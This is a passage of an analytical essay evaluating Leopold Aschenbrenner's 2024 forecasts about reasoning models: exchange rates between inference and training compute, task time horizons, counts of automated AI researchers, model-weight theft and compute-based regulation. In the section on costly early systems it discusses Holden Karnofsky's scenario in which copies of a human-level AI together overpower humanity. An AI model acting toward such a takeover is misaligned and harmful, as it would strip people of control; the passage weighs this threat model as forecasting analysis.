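Kannegieter thought it unlikely that AI companies had a secret breakthrough, since OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had recently said its internal models were not far ahead of the public ones. OpenAI released o1-preview less than six weeks later. Kannegieter had thought chain of thought could not fix how models choose and check their intermediate steps, but OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach a model to do both. His point about training signals has held up better, because the early training methods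 worked best on questions with checkable answers.

### Necessary and near

These views combine two separate beliefs, that AI needed some new way of reasoning beyond what pretraining provides and that researchers would find it soon.

| Who | What they thought was missing | How soon they expected it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown, late 2021 | A general way to scale inference compute | At least a decade |
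| Sutskever, late 2021 | A reasoning method beyond pretraining | Possibly soon, since it might not be hard |
| LeCun, 2022 | Planning with a world model | No date |
| Chollet, June 2024 | Building new programs during a task | No date, but not a simple addition |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Long reasoning with self-correction | Six months to three years |
| Kannegieter, August 2024 | Reasoning about new situations | Probably too late for AGI by 2027 |

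Everyone in the table thought something was missing, so that belief cannot explain why Aschenbrenner expected AGI by 2027 and the sceptics did not. It could even support a long timeline, as it did for Brown in 2021, because AGI would take longer if it required reasoning and nobody knew how to achieve that.

Short-timeline advocates differed from sceptics in believing that the step was near. o1 supported that belief by arriving within three years of Brown's conversation with Sutskever and about three months after Chollet's with Patel. An advocate who says only "I knew models would need to think for longer" is claiming credit for something sceptics also knew.

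The sceptics agreed less than the table suggests. LeCun wanted a different architecture, and Chollet wanted models that changed or built new programs as they worked. Kannegieter doubted that writing out intermediate steps would help enough. Of the people who expected a long wait, only Brown was clearly describing what o1 turned out to be. The others described a similar problem but did not expect this solution. Giving them full credit for o1 would be too generous, as would counting every improvement as an unhobbling.

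Sutskever, Aschenbrenner and the scaling advocates Patel described believed the step was near because they thought a large language model already had most of what it needed, so a fairly modest addition would be enough. The sceptics thought scaling had not provided the important part. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is strong evidence for the first view, at least in mathematics and programming.

A forecaster could get this right for weak reasons. Sutskever worked at a company that already had some early results, and Aschenbrenner relied mostly on analogies. But both correctly predicted something that several capable researchers got wrong.

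### How the sceptics responded to o1 and o3

Some sceptics changed their minds openly. Four months after publishing *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, its writer added a note at the top. Researchers had found that o1-preview did much better on the block problems, including the disguised versions, which the writer called significant evidence that language models could reason generally. The writer also published revised estimates. These accommodated the result after the fact, but the old probabilities stayed on the page, so anyone could see what had changed.

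One of those forecasts did badly. The writer had given a 10% chance that language models alone would reach 85% on ARC before systems that combined them with other software. In December 2024 ARC Prize reported that o3 had scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's computation limit and 87.5% with far more computation.

Two days after ARC Prize published those results, the reader who had called the test-time compute argument weak added a correction. The reader now accepted that extra inference could become reasoning ability, and concluded that Aschenbrenner had known more than he could say. That is possible, and a commenter on the LessWrong post had already suggested that Aschenbrenner might have to stay vague about unhobbling because of his confidentiality agreement with OpenAI.

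In June 2024 Chollet told Patel he was sceptical that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year. He also said he would change his mind about language models if he saw enough cases in which one met a truly new task and adapted on the spot.

After o3's results came out, Chollet wrote that it did adapt to new tasks. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a forum post about his views, quotes him as saying that an ordinary model that writes a single answer struggles with novelty, and that o3 gets past this by generating and running its own programs. He described these programs as chains of thought, which are instructions in ordinary language. He compared the process to AlphaZero's tree search and supposed that a second model evaluated the possible steps.

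Chollet's reading was partly justified, because he had said before o1 that solving ARC required a machine to build new programs during the task, and that program search was doing better on the benchmark than plain language models.

But he distinguished language models from program searchers only after o3 had passed his test. If a model that adapts to something new no longer counts as a language model, no result can count against the claim that language models cannot adapt. His account of the mechanism was also a guess, and a month later DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed that a model could reason at length without a separate evaluator.

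Later reasoning models solved nearly all the original puzzles, and ARC Prize has since released harder sets. Chollet can reasonably say that the first set was never meant to be a complete test of general intelligence, since he told Patel in 2024 that it was imperfect. A narrower criticism is that he underestimated how soon systems built from language models would do well on it.

LeCun seems to have changed the least. In lecture slides from October 2024 on *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Wollowski (2024) quotes him, without dating the remark, as saying that large models were nowhere near human intelligence and were very limited at thinking and planning. In 2026 LeCun was still working on his alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of world model he had proposed in 2022. *Einstein World Models* (2026) cites a paper from that year in which he and his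 colleagues train one directly from pixels.

LeCun has not had to fit o1 into his theory as Chollet did, because he never set a test that o1 passed. His 2022 proposal was about what human-level intelligence would require, and reasoning models can be very useful without settling that. He also gets no credit for o1's success. He thought planning was necessary and was right that more computation per problem would help, but his own design did not produce the gain.

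Brown is the clearest example of a sceptic who gave a reason for his long timeline and dropped the timeline when the reason no longer applied. According to TubeGraph, by December 2024 he thought that none of the remaining research problems would be harder than those already solved.

The podcaster Rob Wiblin recalled in January 2026 that belief in short timelines had spread widely through the AI world after o1 and o3, and that sentiment had then swung back in the second half of 2025, past where it had started. The first swing suggests that many people had not expected reasoning models so soon, because their arrival should have changed forecasts only a little if they had.

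The second swing came when people pointed to other things that models lacked. In October 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said that models still had serious cognitive deficits and called reinforcement learning terrible, though better than the alternatives. A month later, on the episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever, who in 2021 had thought that reasoning might not be so hard, said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, which he called "a very fundamental thing".

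## Whether the gains were as large as forecast

Aschenbrenner estimated that 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more test-time compute might be worth 3 OOMs of pretraining, which he compared to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For this to hold, a tenfold increase in test-time compute had to help about as much as it does in Hex, and the gains had to continue through four such increases. Researchers have now measured both, at least roughly. They have also measured the length of tasks that models can finish, which bears on his picture of a model working for months on one project.

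### What ten times more thinking buys

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, gave a range after o1 came out. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he wrote that one OOM of inference often improves a model as much as 0.5 to 1 OOM of pretraining. He also suggested a rule for adding the two kinds of compute together:

effective OOMs = OOMs of pretraining + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

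Under this rule, 4 OOMs of inference count as 2.8 OOMs of training. Ord's example is a model that used 10²⁴ operations in training and, with 4 OOMs more inference, performs like one that used 10²⁷. This example matches Aschenbrenner's estimate exactly, but the two are hardly independent, because Ord took his range from Jones's Hex study, which Aschenbrenner had also used, and from the 2023 report by Villalobos and Atkinson.

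In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla published new evidence in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which he wrote on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He grouped benchmark runs by the model's training compute and the number of tokens it used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. He then looked for the number of tokens each training group needed to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

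Ruiloba Portilla reports this gap as 1.4 OOMs, but 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, or 1.16 OOMs. The 1.4 is probably a slip from "fourteenfold". The corrected figure is almost the same as the one from Hex.

The figure is still rough because the groups mix models from different companies and dates, so some of the advantage of the 10²⁵ group may come from newer methods. He also counts tokens, and a larger model usually does more arithmetic for each one. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on the same day, and the larger model took 9 times as much training compute but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. If that ratio were typical, a fourteenfold gap in tokens would be about a tenfold gap in inference compute, which would be an even trade between training and inference compute.

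In 2025 Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for a family of models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. On GPQA, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much to match o1. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks, the typical gain was equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute, though individual estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain.

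Epoch also published token counts for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With extended thinking off, the model generated 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor, and turning it on multiplied that by another 10 to 20. With extended thinking on, the model therefore generated 20 to 60 times as many tokens as its predecessor, or 1.3 to 1.8 OOMs more, for a gain equivalent to about 1 OOM of pretraining.

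| Evidence | OOMs of inference per OOM of training | What +4 OOMs of inference would be worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hex programs, as Aschenbrenner used them | 1.2 | 3.3 OOMs |
| Ord's range | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 OOMs |
| GPQA scores, as published | 1.4 | 2.9 OOMs |
| GPQA scores, recalculated | 1.16 | 3.45 OOMs |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.3 to 1.8 | 2.2 to 3.1 OOMs |

Aschenbrenner's rate has held up surprisingly well for a figure taken from a board game. The table's last column is weaker, because it assumes that rates measured mostly over one or two orders of magnitude would hold for four.

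### Where the trade stops

They generally don't hold for four in a single model. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by half-year of release and found that scores levelled off in every period. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not get the best score. The number of tokens a model could use before its score levelled off generally grew from one period to the next, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend.

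In a July note on how to measure ability, METR (2026) also contrasts agents with people. As spending on a task rises, an agent's score flattens sooner than a person's, which the author thinks is true of most tasks today. Aschenbrenner's analogy with a scientist who gets months instead of minutes depends on the two curves having a similar shape.

The trade also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Both usually improved with more effort, and the larger one scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about 5 times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks. This is a problem for the essay's forecast, which was about long, difficult projects, because thinking for longer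 seems to be the poorest substitute for a bigger model on such tasks.

Epoch found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, including a test of creative writing and GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. Epoch adds that benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning models do best on tasks of that kind, so the share of ordinary work that gains little may well be larger.

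The best example of a gain across the full 4 OOMs comes from the ARC puzzles. Ord points out that o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini without reaching a plateau, and scores rose from around 10% to 88%. But o1-mini and o3 are different models with different training, so the comparison doesn't show that o1-mini would have gained as much from the same compute budget. It does show that OpenAI found ways to use 4 more OOMs within a few months.

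### Why a long chain uses tokens better than a vote

The gains from voting level off after about 40 samples, while reasoning models keep improving for much longer. The samples are generated independently, so if one shows that an approach fails, the others may still waste tokens on it.

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. A single attempt succeeds 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time. If the model learns to check each step, which doubles the tokens, and repairs four out of five mistakes, each step succeeds 98% of the time and the whole attempt succeeds 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of the time. Matching that with unchecked attempts would take about nine of them and a perfect judge to pick out the right one. If the model chose its answer by a plain vote among unchecked attempts, it might never reach 67%.

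The measured gap between the gains from voting and from longer chains of thought is also large. On the 2024 AIME, a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by about 4 points. On a mock version of the same contest, longer chains of thought raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 45 points. The models and problems differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

Separate attempts help when a program can test each one, but they can't replace one long attempt when the task is long. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in 2026, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 3 million tokens each would presumably all have stopped partway.

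### How many tokens models now use

Aschenbrenner's table starts at the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently and ends 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) higher, in the millions. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use up to 64,000 tokens to think about a question, 2.3 OOMs above a starting point of 300. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high setting used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. FrontierMath has a few hundred problems, so o4-mini used something like 100,000 tokens on each.

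Agents, which work through a task with tools instead of answering one question, use far more tokens. On AISI's suite of short cybersecurity tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and a few of those needed 50 million. AISI also cites Epoch's MirrorCode test, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

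So models went well past the bottom row of the table within about two years of the essay. The comparison somewhat favors the essay's forecast, because AISI counts all the tokens an agent consumes, whereas Aschenbrenner counted only thinking. An agent may reread its whole transcript at each step. If it adds 2,000 tokens at each of 100 steps, it writes 200,000 tokens, but if it rereads everything so far each time, it processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million.

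Even allowing for that, agents seem to need more tokens for the same work than Aschenbrenner assumed. He estimated that an hour of a person's thought equals 6,000 tokens and a workweek 240,000. By AISI's measurements, a task that takes a skilled person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. Rereading must explain a good part of this difference, but nobody has published a breakdown showing how much.

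### The same model with a larger budget

The cleanest test is to raise one model's token budget and change nothing else. AISI did this for its cybersecurity tasks and reported the results as an 80% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model completes tasks of that length 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. One model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

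Twenty times the tokens therefore allowed tasks six or seven times as long, whereas in Aschenbrenner's table it allows twenty times the work. The difference compounds as tokens increase. If a sevenfold gain for every twentyfold increase held over all 4 OOMs, the horizon would grow about 400-fold, and a model that started at 3 minutes would reach about 20 hours instead of 500. That extrapolates from one kind of task over 1.3 OOMs, so it only illustrates how sensitive his last row is to the assumption of proportional gains.

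On public benchmarks, AISI found that a tenfold increase in budget improved software engineering scores by about 25%. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code, and little where feedback is weak.

AISI also found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones. For models of the past year, the horizon trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This seems to conflict with Ruiloba Portilla's finding of no trend in the gain per token, but his data came mostly from tests with short questions, while AISI's came from long tasks with tools. In the 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argues that single benchmark scores don't show such differences and that evaluators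 should publish curves of performance against compute.

### METR's time horizons

METR publishes the best-known measurements of task length. It times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve to each model's successes, and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. METR's January 2026 update (METR, 2026) put GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, close to the "few minutes" in Aschenbrenner's first row. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

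At Aschenbrenner's rate of 6,000 tokens an hour, 16 hours is 96,000 tokens. That is about 2.5 orders of magnitude above his starting point, and falls between half a workday and a workweek in his table. The bottom row of the table corresponds to about 500 hours, roughly 30 times as long.

The figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The true horizon may be considerably longer, and MirrorCode suggests that it is for work that a program can test. There is no comparable evidence for open-ended projects that take months.

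The 16-hour horizon is also a measure of difficulty, according to METR, rather than of how long the model worked. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure of 96,000 tokens converts the 16 hours into the essay's units, and the model itself may have used far more.

Not all of the growth came from thinking for longer. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks while preventing them from writing any reasoning (chain of thought, or "CoT") before the answer. GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take a person about three minutes. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens of reasoning for questions that hard. So the later model could answer some questions without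 visible reasoning that the earlier one had to work through in writing.

This horizon without reasoning has doubled about once a year since 2019, with wide uncertainty. In METR's original study, the horizon on software tasks with reasoning had doubled about every seven months. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most capability gains since then have come from written reasoning. That supports Aschenbrenner's view of where the biggest gains would come from, although the two trends were measured on different sets of tasks.

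Models now appear to be getting more out of each token as well as using more tokens. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) ran the same tests on OpenAI's newest model and put its horizon without reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Ward and colleagues had projected about 25 minutes for 2030. The new estimate is rough because Astra gets nearly everything in the test suite right.

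Tools and the software around a model also affect performance, but in its earlier work on cyber tasks, AISI said it could not precisely separate their contribution from the model's. It did find that the ability to use a long budget depends on the model, since models with the same type of software differed in how well they used one.

Redwood Research's 2026 post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* draws a further distinction that helps in judging the essay. A model that uses twice the tokens on a task twice as long is doing more work at the same efficiency, as a person would. The post reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to what a person would cost on the same task. Its author suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International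 Mathematical Olympiad. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement, and the post's graphs use made-up data to illustrate the idea.

Aschenbrenner conflated these two things. His table of working times is about doing longer tasks at a constant number of tokens per hour of human work, while his +4 for +3 exchange rate is about getting more from a fixed model by using more inference compute. If the Redwood post is right, the table's general direction was a better guide to 2025 than the exchange rate.

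### Thinking time and training

A reasoning model differs from its predecessor both in its training and in how long it thinks. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord separated the gains from each for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and drew a line through the newer model's scores at different thinking budgets. The gain from training alone is the difference between the older model's score and the line at the same number of tokens. Any further increase in score along the line is the gain from longer thinking.

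| Test | Gain from training alone | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH level 5 (contest problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch had used the same pair of models and found a roughly even split. Part of the disagreement arises because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 2 to 3 times as many tokens even with extended thinking off. Epoch credited the resulting gain to training, while Ord's method credits it to thinking. The units also differ, since Epoch converted scores into equivalent training compute and Ord left them as percentage points.

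Under either split, developers couldn't have had the larger share without the smaller, because the older model couldn't have used chains up to 30 times as long. Reinforcement learning taught the newer model to do that. Ord accepts this, and describes the main effect of the training as making long chains worth paying for.

It is less clear how much further reinforcement learning can go. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares the two plots OpenAI published with o1. The compute axes have no numbers, but he judges that each covers about a 100-fold range. Over that range, more inference raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. He concludes that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

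In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs, but said the data were thin. It cited a study in which one training algorithm improved more than twice as fast with compute as a common alternative, so a slope measured in 2024 may be a poor guide to 2026. Training lets models use longer chains of thought on the hardest problems, but Epoch's FrontierMath figures show that it also lets them solve previously hard problems with fewer tokens. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at its low setting matched o4-mini's 27% score with about 5 million output tokens, roughly a ninth of what o4-mini had used eight months earlier.

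Some of this progress came from a one-time increase in training compute. The Decoder reported Epoch's 2025 estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, from a small base, and could catch up with the total training compute of leading models within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought at the time that $1 million of such training was enough for major progress, and companies were already planning to spend hundreds of millions. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post that forecasts human-level AI within a few years, still predicts that horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because reasoning training cannot keep scaling this quickly.

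### How close the forecast came

Taken literally, the +4 for +3 forecast may never get a proper test. The test would compare a GPT-4-sized model that thinks 10,000 times longer with a larger model that has a thousand times GPT-4's effective pretraining and no long reasoning. Nobody has built the larger model, and Epoch doubts there is enough training text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than the largest of 2025.

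The nearest substitute is Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for models that don't reason. By September 2026 the difference had added up to about 16 points. That is about two years of progress at the pace before April 2024, which Epoch AI puts at about 8 points a year. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out almost three years apart, so on this crude comparison, reasoning models have added perhaps three-quarters of the GPT-3-to-GPT-4 jump Aschenbrenner named.

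That probably overstates the effect of longer thinking. The 16 points include the effects of better training, and developers have had little reason to keep improving models that don't reason. Epoch also dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview.

The forecast was therefore about right on how much compute extra thinking would take and, in mathematics and programming, probably not far off on the total gain. It was too high for writing and other work that is hard to check, because Aschenbrenner used one rate for everything. It also overestimated task length. Models were using millions of tokens by 2026, as he had imagined, but outside work that a program can test, they could complete tasks of hours or days with those tokens, not the months he had forecast.

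## Whether the forecasters drew the right consequences for their plans

Longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer a model gives. A forecaster who expected gains from longer thinking should also have expected this cost and planned for it. Aschenbrenner published a detailed plan along with his forecast, so readers can check whether he did.

### What Aschenbrenner proposed

Aschenbrenner expects AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, perhaps a year later. During that year, millions of copies of a model that can do AI research would make ten years' worth of algorithmic progress. Most of his plan is about getting through that year safely.

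| Part of the plan | What he proposes or expects | What it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locked-down laboratories | Data centres with no outside connection, strict vetting of staff, military-grade physical security | A thief who copies the model or learns the key methods can catch up at once |
| A lead over China | The United States and its allies stay about two years ahead, then offer rivals a deal | Better algorithms, kept secret, are worth a cluster 10 to 100 times larger |
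| A government-run project | The leading companies join a national effort by 2027 or 2028 | Superintelligence decides wars, and no start-up can guard or command it |
| Automated alignment research | The first slightly superhuman systems work out how to control their successors | Millions of copies are available, and people can trust their work |

Aschenbrenner wants a lead over China for military reasons and also for alignment, which means getting an AI system to do reliably what its developers intend. He wants the leading country to be able to stop for six months in the middle of the rapid progress if its safety measurements look bad. He thinks a country two months ahead could not risk that.

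He doesn't expect chips alone to keep the United States ahead, so he puts great weight on secrecy. By his estimate, Chinese AI chips were only two or three times worse for the money in 2024, and in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. He presents the government project mainly as a forecast of what Washington will do, whether or not anyone likes it.

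### How many automated researchers

Aschenbrenner gets his count of automated researchers from the price of running a model. At GPT-4 Turbo's price of three cents per thousand tokens, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. Renting one A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, cost about a dollar an hour. He expects the world to have the equivalent of tens of millions of A100s for running models in 2027. With 30 million of them:

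30 million chips × 33,000 tokens an hour ≈ 1 trillion tokens an hour

1 trillion ÷ 6,000 tokens per human hour ≈ 167 million researchers

He rounds this up to the 200 million mentioned earlier, then halves it to leave chips for experiments.

The calculation assumes that a token from the 2027 model costs no more than one from GPT-4 Turbo. Aschenbrenner defends this with a standard scaling rule that a model's size, and so its cost per token, grows with the square root of its training compute. Five OOMs more effective compute would then raise the cost per token by 2.5 OOMs. But he expects about half of the five OOMs to come from better algorithms, which would cancel the increase if they cut the cost of running the model by the same factor. He accepts that better algorithms often make models cheaper to run, but not always.

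Longer thinking doesn't reduce this count by itself. Suppose the models work on half-hour tasks that take 3,000 tokens each. The chips finish 333 million tasks an hour, which is 167 million hours of human work. If the models work instead on 50-hour projects that take 300,000 tokens each, the chips finish 3.3 million projects an hour, which is also 167 million hours of human work. Each project uses a hundred times more compute than a task but also replaces a hundred times more labour. This is why Aschenbrenner could say his sum already covers the extra test-time compute.

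The number of researchers falls if a model needs more tokens than a person would for the same work. If the 50-hour project takes 30 million tokens instead of 300,000, the chips finish only 33,000 projects an hour, which is the work of 1.7 million researchers instead of 167 million.

The AI Security Institute's figure for an hour-long cybersecurity task is millions of tokens. Three million would be 500 times Aschenbrenner's 6,000 and would reduce the number of researchers to about 330,000. That is probably too pessimistic, because much of the total is rereading, which costs less per token. Still, a reduction of at least tenfold seems likely for current agents.

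Aschenbrenner's argument can still hold with far fewer automated researchers. He guesses that a leading laboratory might need thousands of researchers by the late 2020s just to keep progress at its present rate, since easy ideas run out. Even 330,000 would be roughly a hundred times that. But he calls a tenfold speed-up conservative because he is counting on a million times more research effort. With only a thousand times more, that estimate is no longer obviously conservative.

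He also seems to count the models' speed twice. He supposes that each copy already thinks five times faster than a person, then calculates that developers could exchange 100 million such copies for about a million that run at 100 times human speed. But his estimate of 100 million allowed each copy only 6,000 tokens an hour, which is human speed. A copy that thinks five times faster uses 30,000, so the same chips would run 20 million copies, which developers could exchange for about 200,000 at 100 times human speed.

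The token rate matters most for Aschenbrenner's answer to the objection he takes most seriously, that AI research needs experiments and the chips to run them. He replies that automated researchers could think perhaps 1,000 times more than people before each experiment, and so waste fewer. He imagines 1,000 of them each spending the equivalent of a month checking the code for one run. At his rates this takes about 960 million tokens and costs about $29,000, which is a bargain if it keeps a bug from ruining a large experiment. If the models need 500 times as many tokens, the check costs $14 million, and for many experiments it would be cheaper to risk the bug.

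### Costly and few, at first

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Ord (2025) asks what changes if most of the growth in compute goes into running models. He separates inference at deployment, which serves users, from inference during training, because the two have nearly opposite effects.

After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run copies of it, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the number in the millions. Ord points out that if the model gets its ability from using 100 times more inference on each task, the developer can take on only 1% as many tasks as it could with an equally capable model that relied on pretraining. Or, he says, each copy can be seen as working 100 times more slowly.

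The 1% figure is probably too low, because the equally capable pretrained model would be larger and use more compute per token. Ord's rule of thumb is that 2 OOMs of inference are worth about 1.4 OOMs of training. Under the square-root rule, a model with 1.4 OOMs more training uses about five times as much compute per token. The developer would then run about 5% as many tasks on the same chips, which is still a big drop.

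Ord also expects the first human-level systems to be expensive, possibly more expensive than hiring people. In earlier forecasts, they cost much less than human labour from the start, so their owners could put the profits into more chips and run more copies. An expensive system would delay that loop, so researchers could study the system and officials could see it working before it changed the economy.

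Kidd came to a similar conclusion early in 2025 in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. He considered a scenario from the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which whoever trains the first human-level AI can use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, and the copies together overpower humanity. OpenAI's o3 had just cost about $3,000 per puzzle at its highest setting on the ARC benchmark. Kidd thought the scenario was much less plausible if the first AGIs cost that much to run. He became less worried about vast numbers of fast copies and slightly more worried about a system that thinks better than people.

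The main reply is that inference is getting cheaper. Kidd himself estimated that inference costs fall about tenfold a year, which would cut the cost of a $3,000 task to $3 in three years. Epoch found a ninefold saving in tokens on FrontierMath, which also suggests that costs are falling. If a system costs 100 times what a person would charge and its cost falls tenfold each year, it will match the person's price in two years.

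This doesn't refute Ord, because prices fall for a fixed level of ability and he is talking about the first system to reach a new one. The reply shows that the expensive period would probably be short. In Aschenbrenner's timetable, that period could mean a delay of a year or two between AGI and superintelligence. Aschenbrenner had partly allowed for this, writing that full automation might take a year or two longer than he expected while developers worked on several things, including faster inference.

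Epoch AI gives another reason not to expect copies to stay few, in an article on the advantage of training a model once and running it many times. It starts from two assumptions. Twice as much inference compute runs twice as many copies and produces twice the output, and a developer can make up for x times less training with x^c times more inference. Together they give:

output ∝ I × T^c

I is inference compute, T is training compute, and c is the exchange rate between them, which Epoch estimates at around 1. With c = 1, a developer that doubles both kinds of compute gets four times the output, because it runs twice as many copies and each uses its compute twice as well. So models can think for longer even as the number of copies grows, as long as the stock of chips keeps growing. Ord notes that leading companies may already have 100 times the effective compute of the first data centres that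 served GPT-4, enough to let a model think 100 times longer without serving fewer people.

Epoch AI says the exchange works only over a few orders of magnitude. The formula also leaves out how prices would fall as AI produces more, and it adds up the copies' output, which is more accurate for writing code than for having a good research idea.

### What a thief would get

Aschenbrenner's case for extreme security starts from the fact that a finished model is a file. He writes that he worries most about China stealing an automated researcher just before rapid progress begins, then using it to catch up.

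Ord thinks inference scaling makes stolen weights somewhat less valuable. If training stays at about the level of GPT-5 while inference per task grows a hundredfold, running the model becomes the main expense, and a thief has to pay it too. Kidd adds that a terrorist group could steal such a model and still not have the money to get much out of it.

That helps less against a thief who wants to solve only one problem. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens. Producing a token takes roughly as much computation as processing one in pretraining, and often less, so someone who stole the model could generate a billion tokens on one problem using about a ten-thousandth of the training compute. Ord accepts this and says some misuse risks could rise, such as the risk of someone getting information about chemical or biological weapons, because more models could reach a dangerous level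 on a few tasks. The same applies to models whose developers publish the weights.

It also does little to stop the thief Aschenbrenner fears most, who has a government's money and, by Aschenbrenner's account, could build enormous data centres. Kidd expects the country with more chips and power to have the advantage even if both countries have the same model. But he notes that a model that relies on inference can be smaller, and smaller files are easier to steal. One proposed defence limits how much data can leave a data centre. If the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to take a one-terabyte model but only 10 to take one a tenth of the size.

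Aschenbrenner got one easily missed consequence right. He wanted data centres that run models to be as secure as those that train them, and worried in a footnote that people underrated this risk. More inference strengthens his point because developers can, as Ord observes, spread inference across many sites much more easily than a training run, so there would be more places to guard.

Aschenbrenner was less right about secrets. He warned in June 2024 that, within 12 to 24 months, American laboratories would develop and then leak the key methods for AGI, including reinforcement learning and self-play. He was right that an important method was close. But DeepSeek published a working recipe for a reasoning model four months after o1's release. Whether or not DeepSeek had help, other companies could evidently reproduce the method quickly once they knew it was possible. Tighter security at OpenAI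 might have delayed them, but it seems unlikely to have produced a two-year lead.

### Rules that count training compute

Many governments and researchers chose training compute to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since rescinded, and California's law SB 53 both used 10²⁶. The model in Ord's example was trained with 10²⁴ operations, so it falls below all of these thresholds, even though longer thinking makes it perform like one trained with 10²⁷.

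Ord doesn't conclude that governments should drop the thresholds. The largest models also gain from longer thinking, so the most capable systems will probably still be above them. He suggests adding a lower threshold for models trained in long reasoning, or testing directly what a model can do with a large inference budget. Either would make the rules more complicated. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference into account.

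This is a small problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because he never relied on such rules. He dismissed licensing and safety standards as a category error for a technology he thought governments would have to run themselves. The problem is bigger for people who expected AGI soon and hoped to regulate it through training compute.

### When the thinking goes into training

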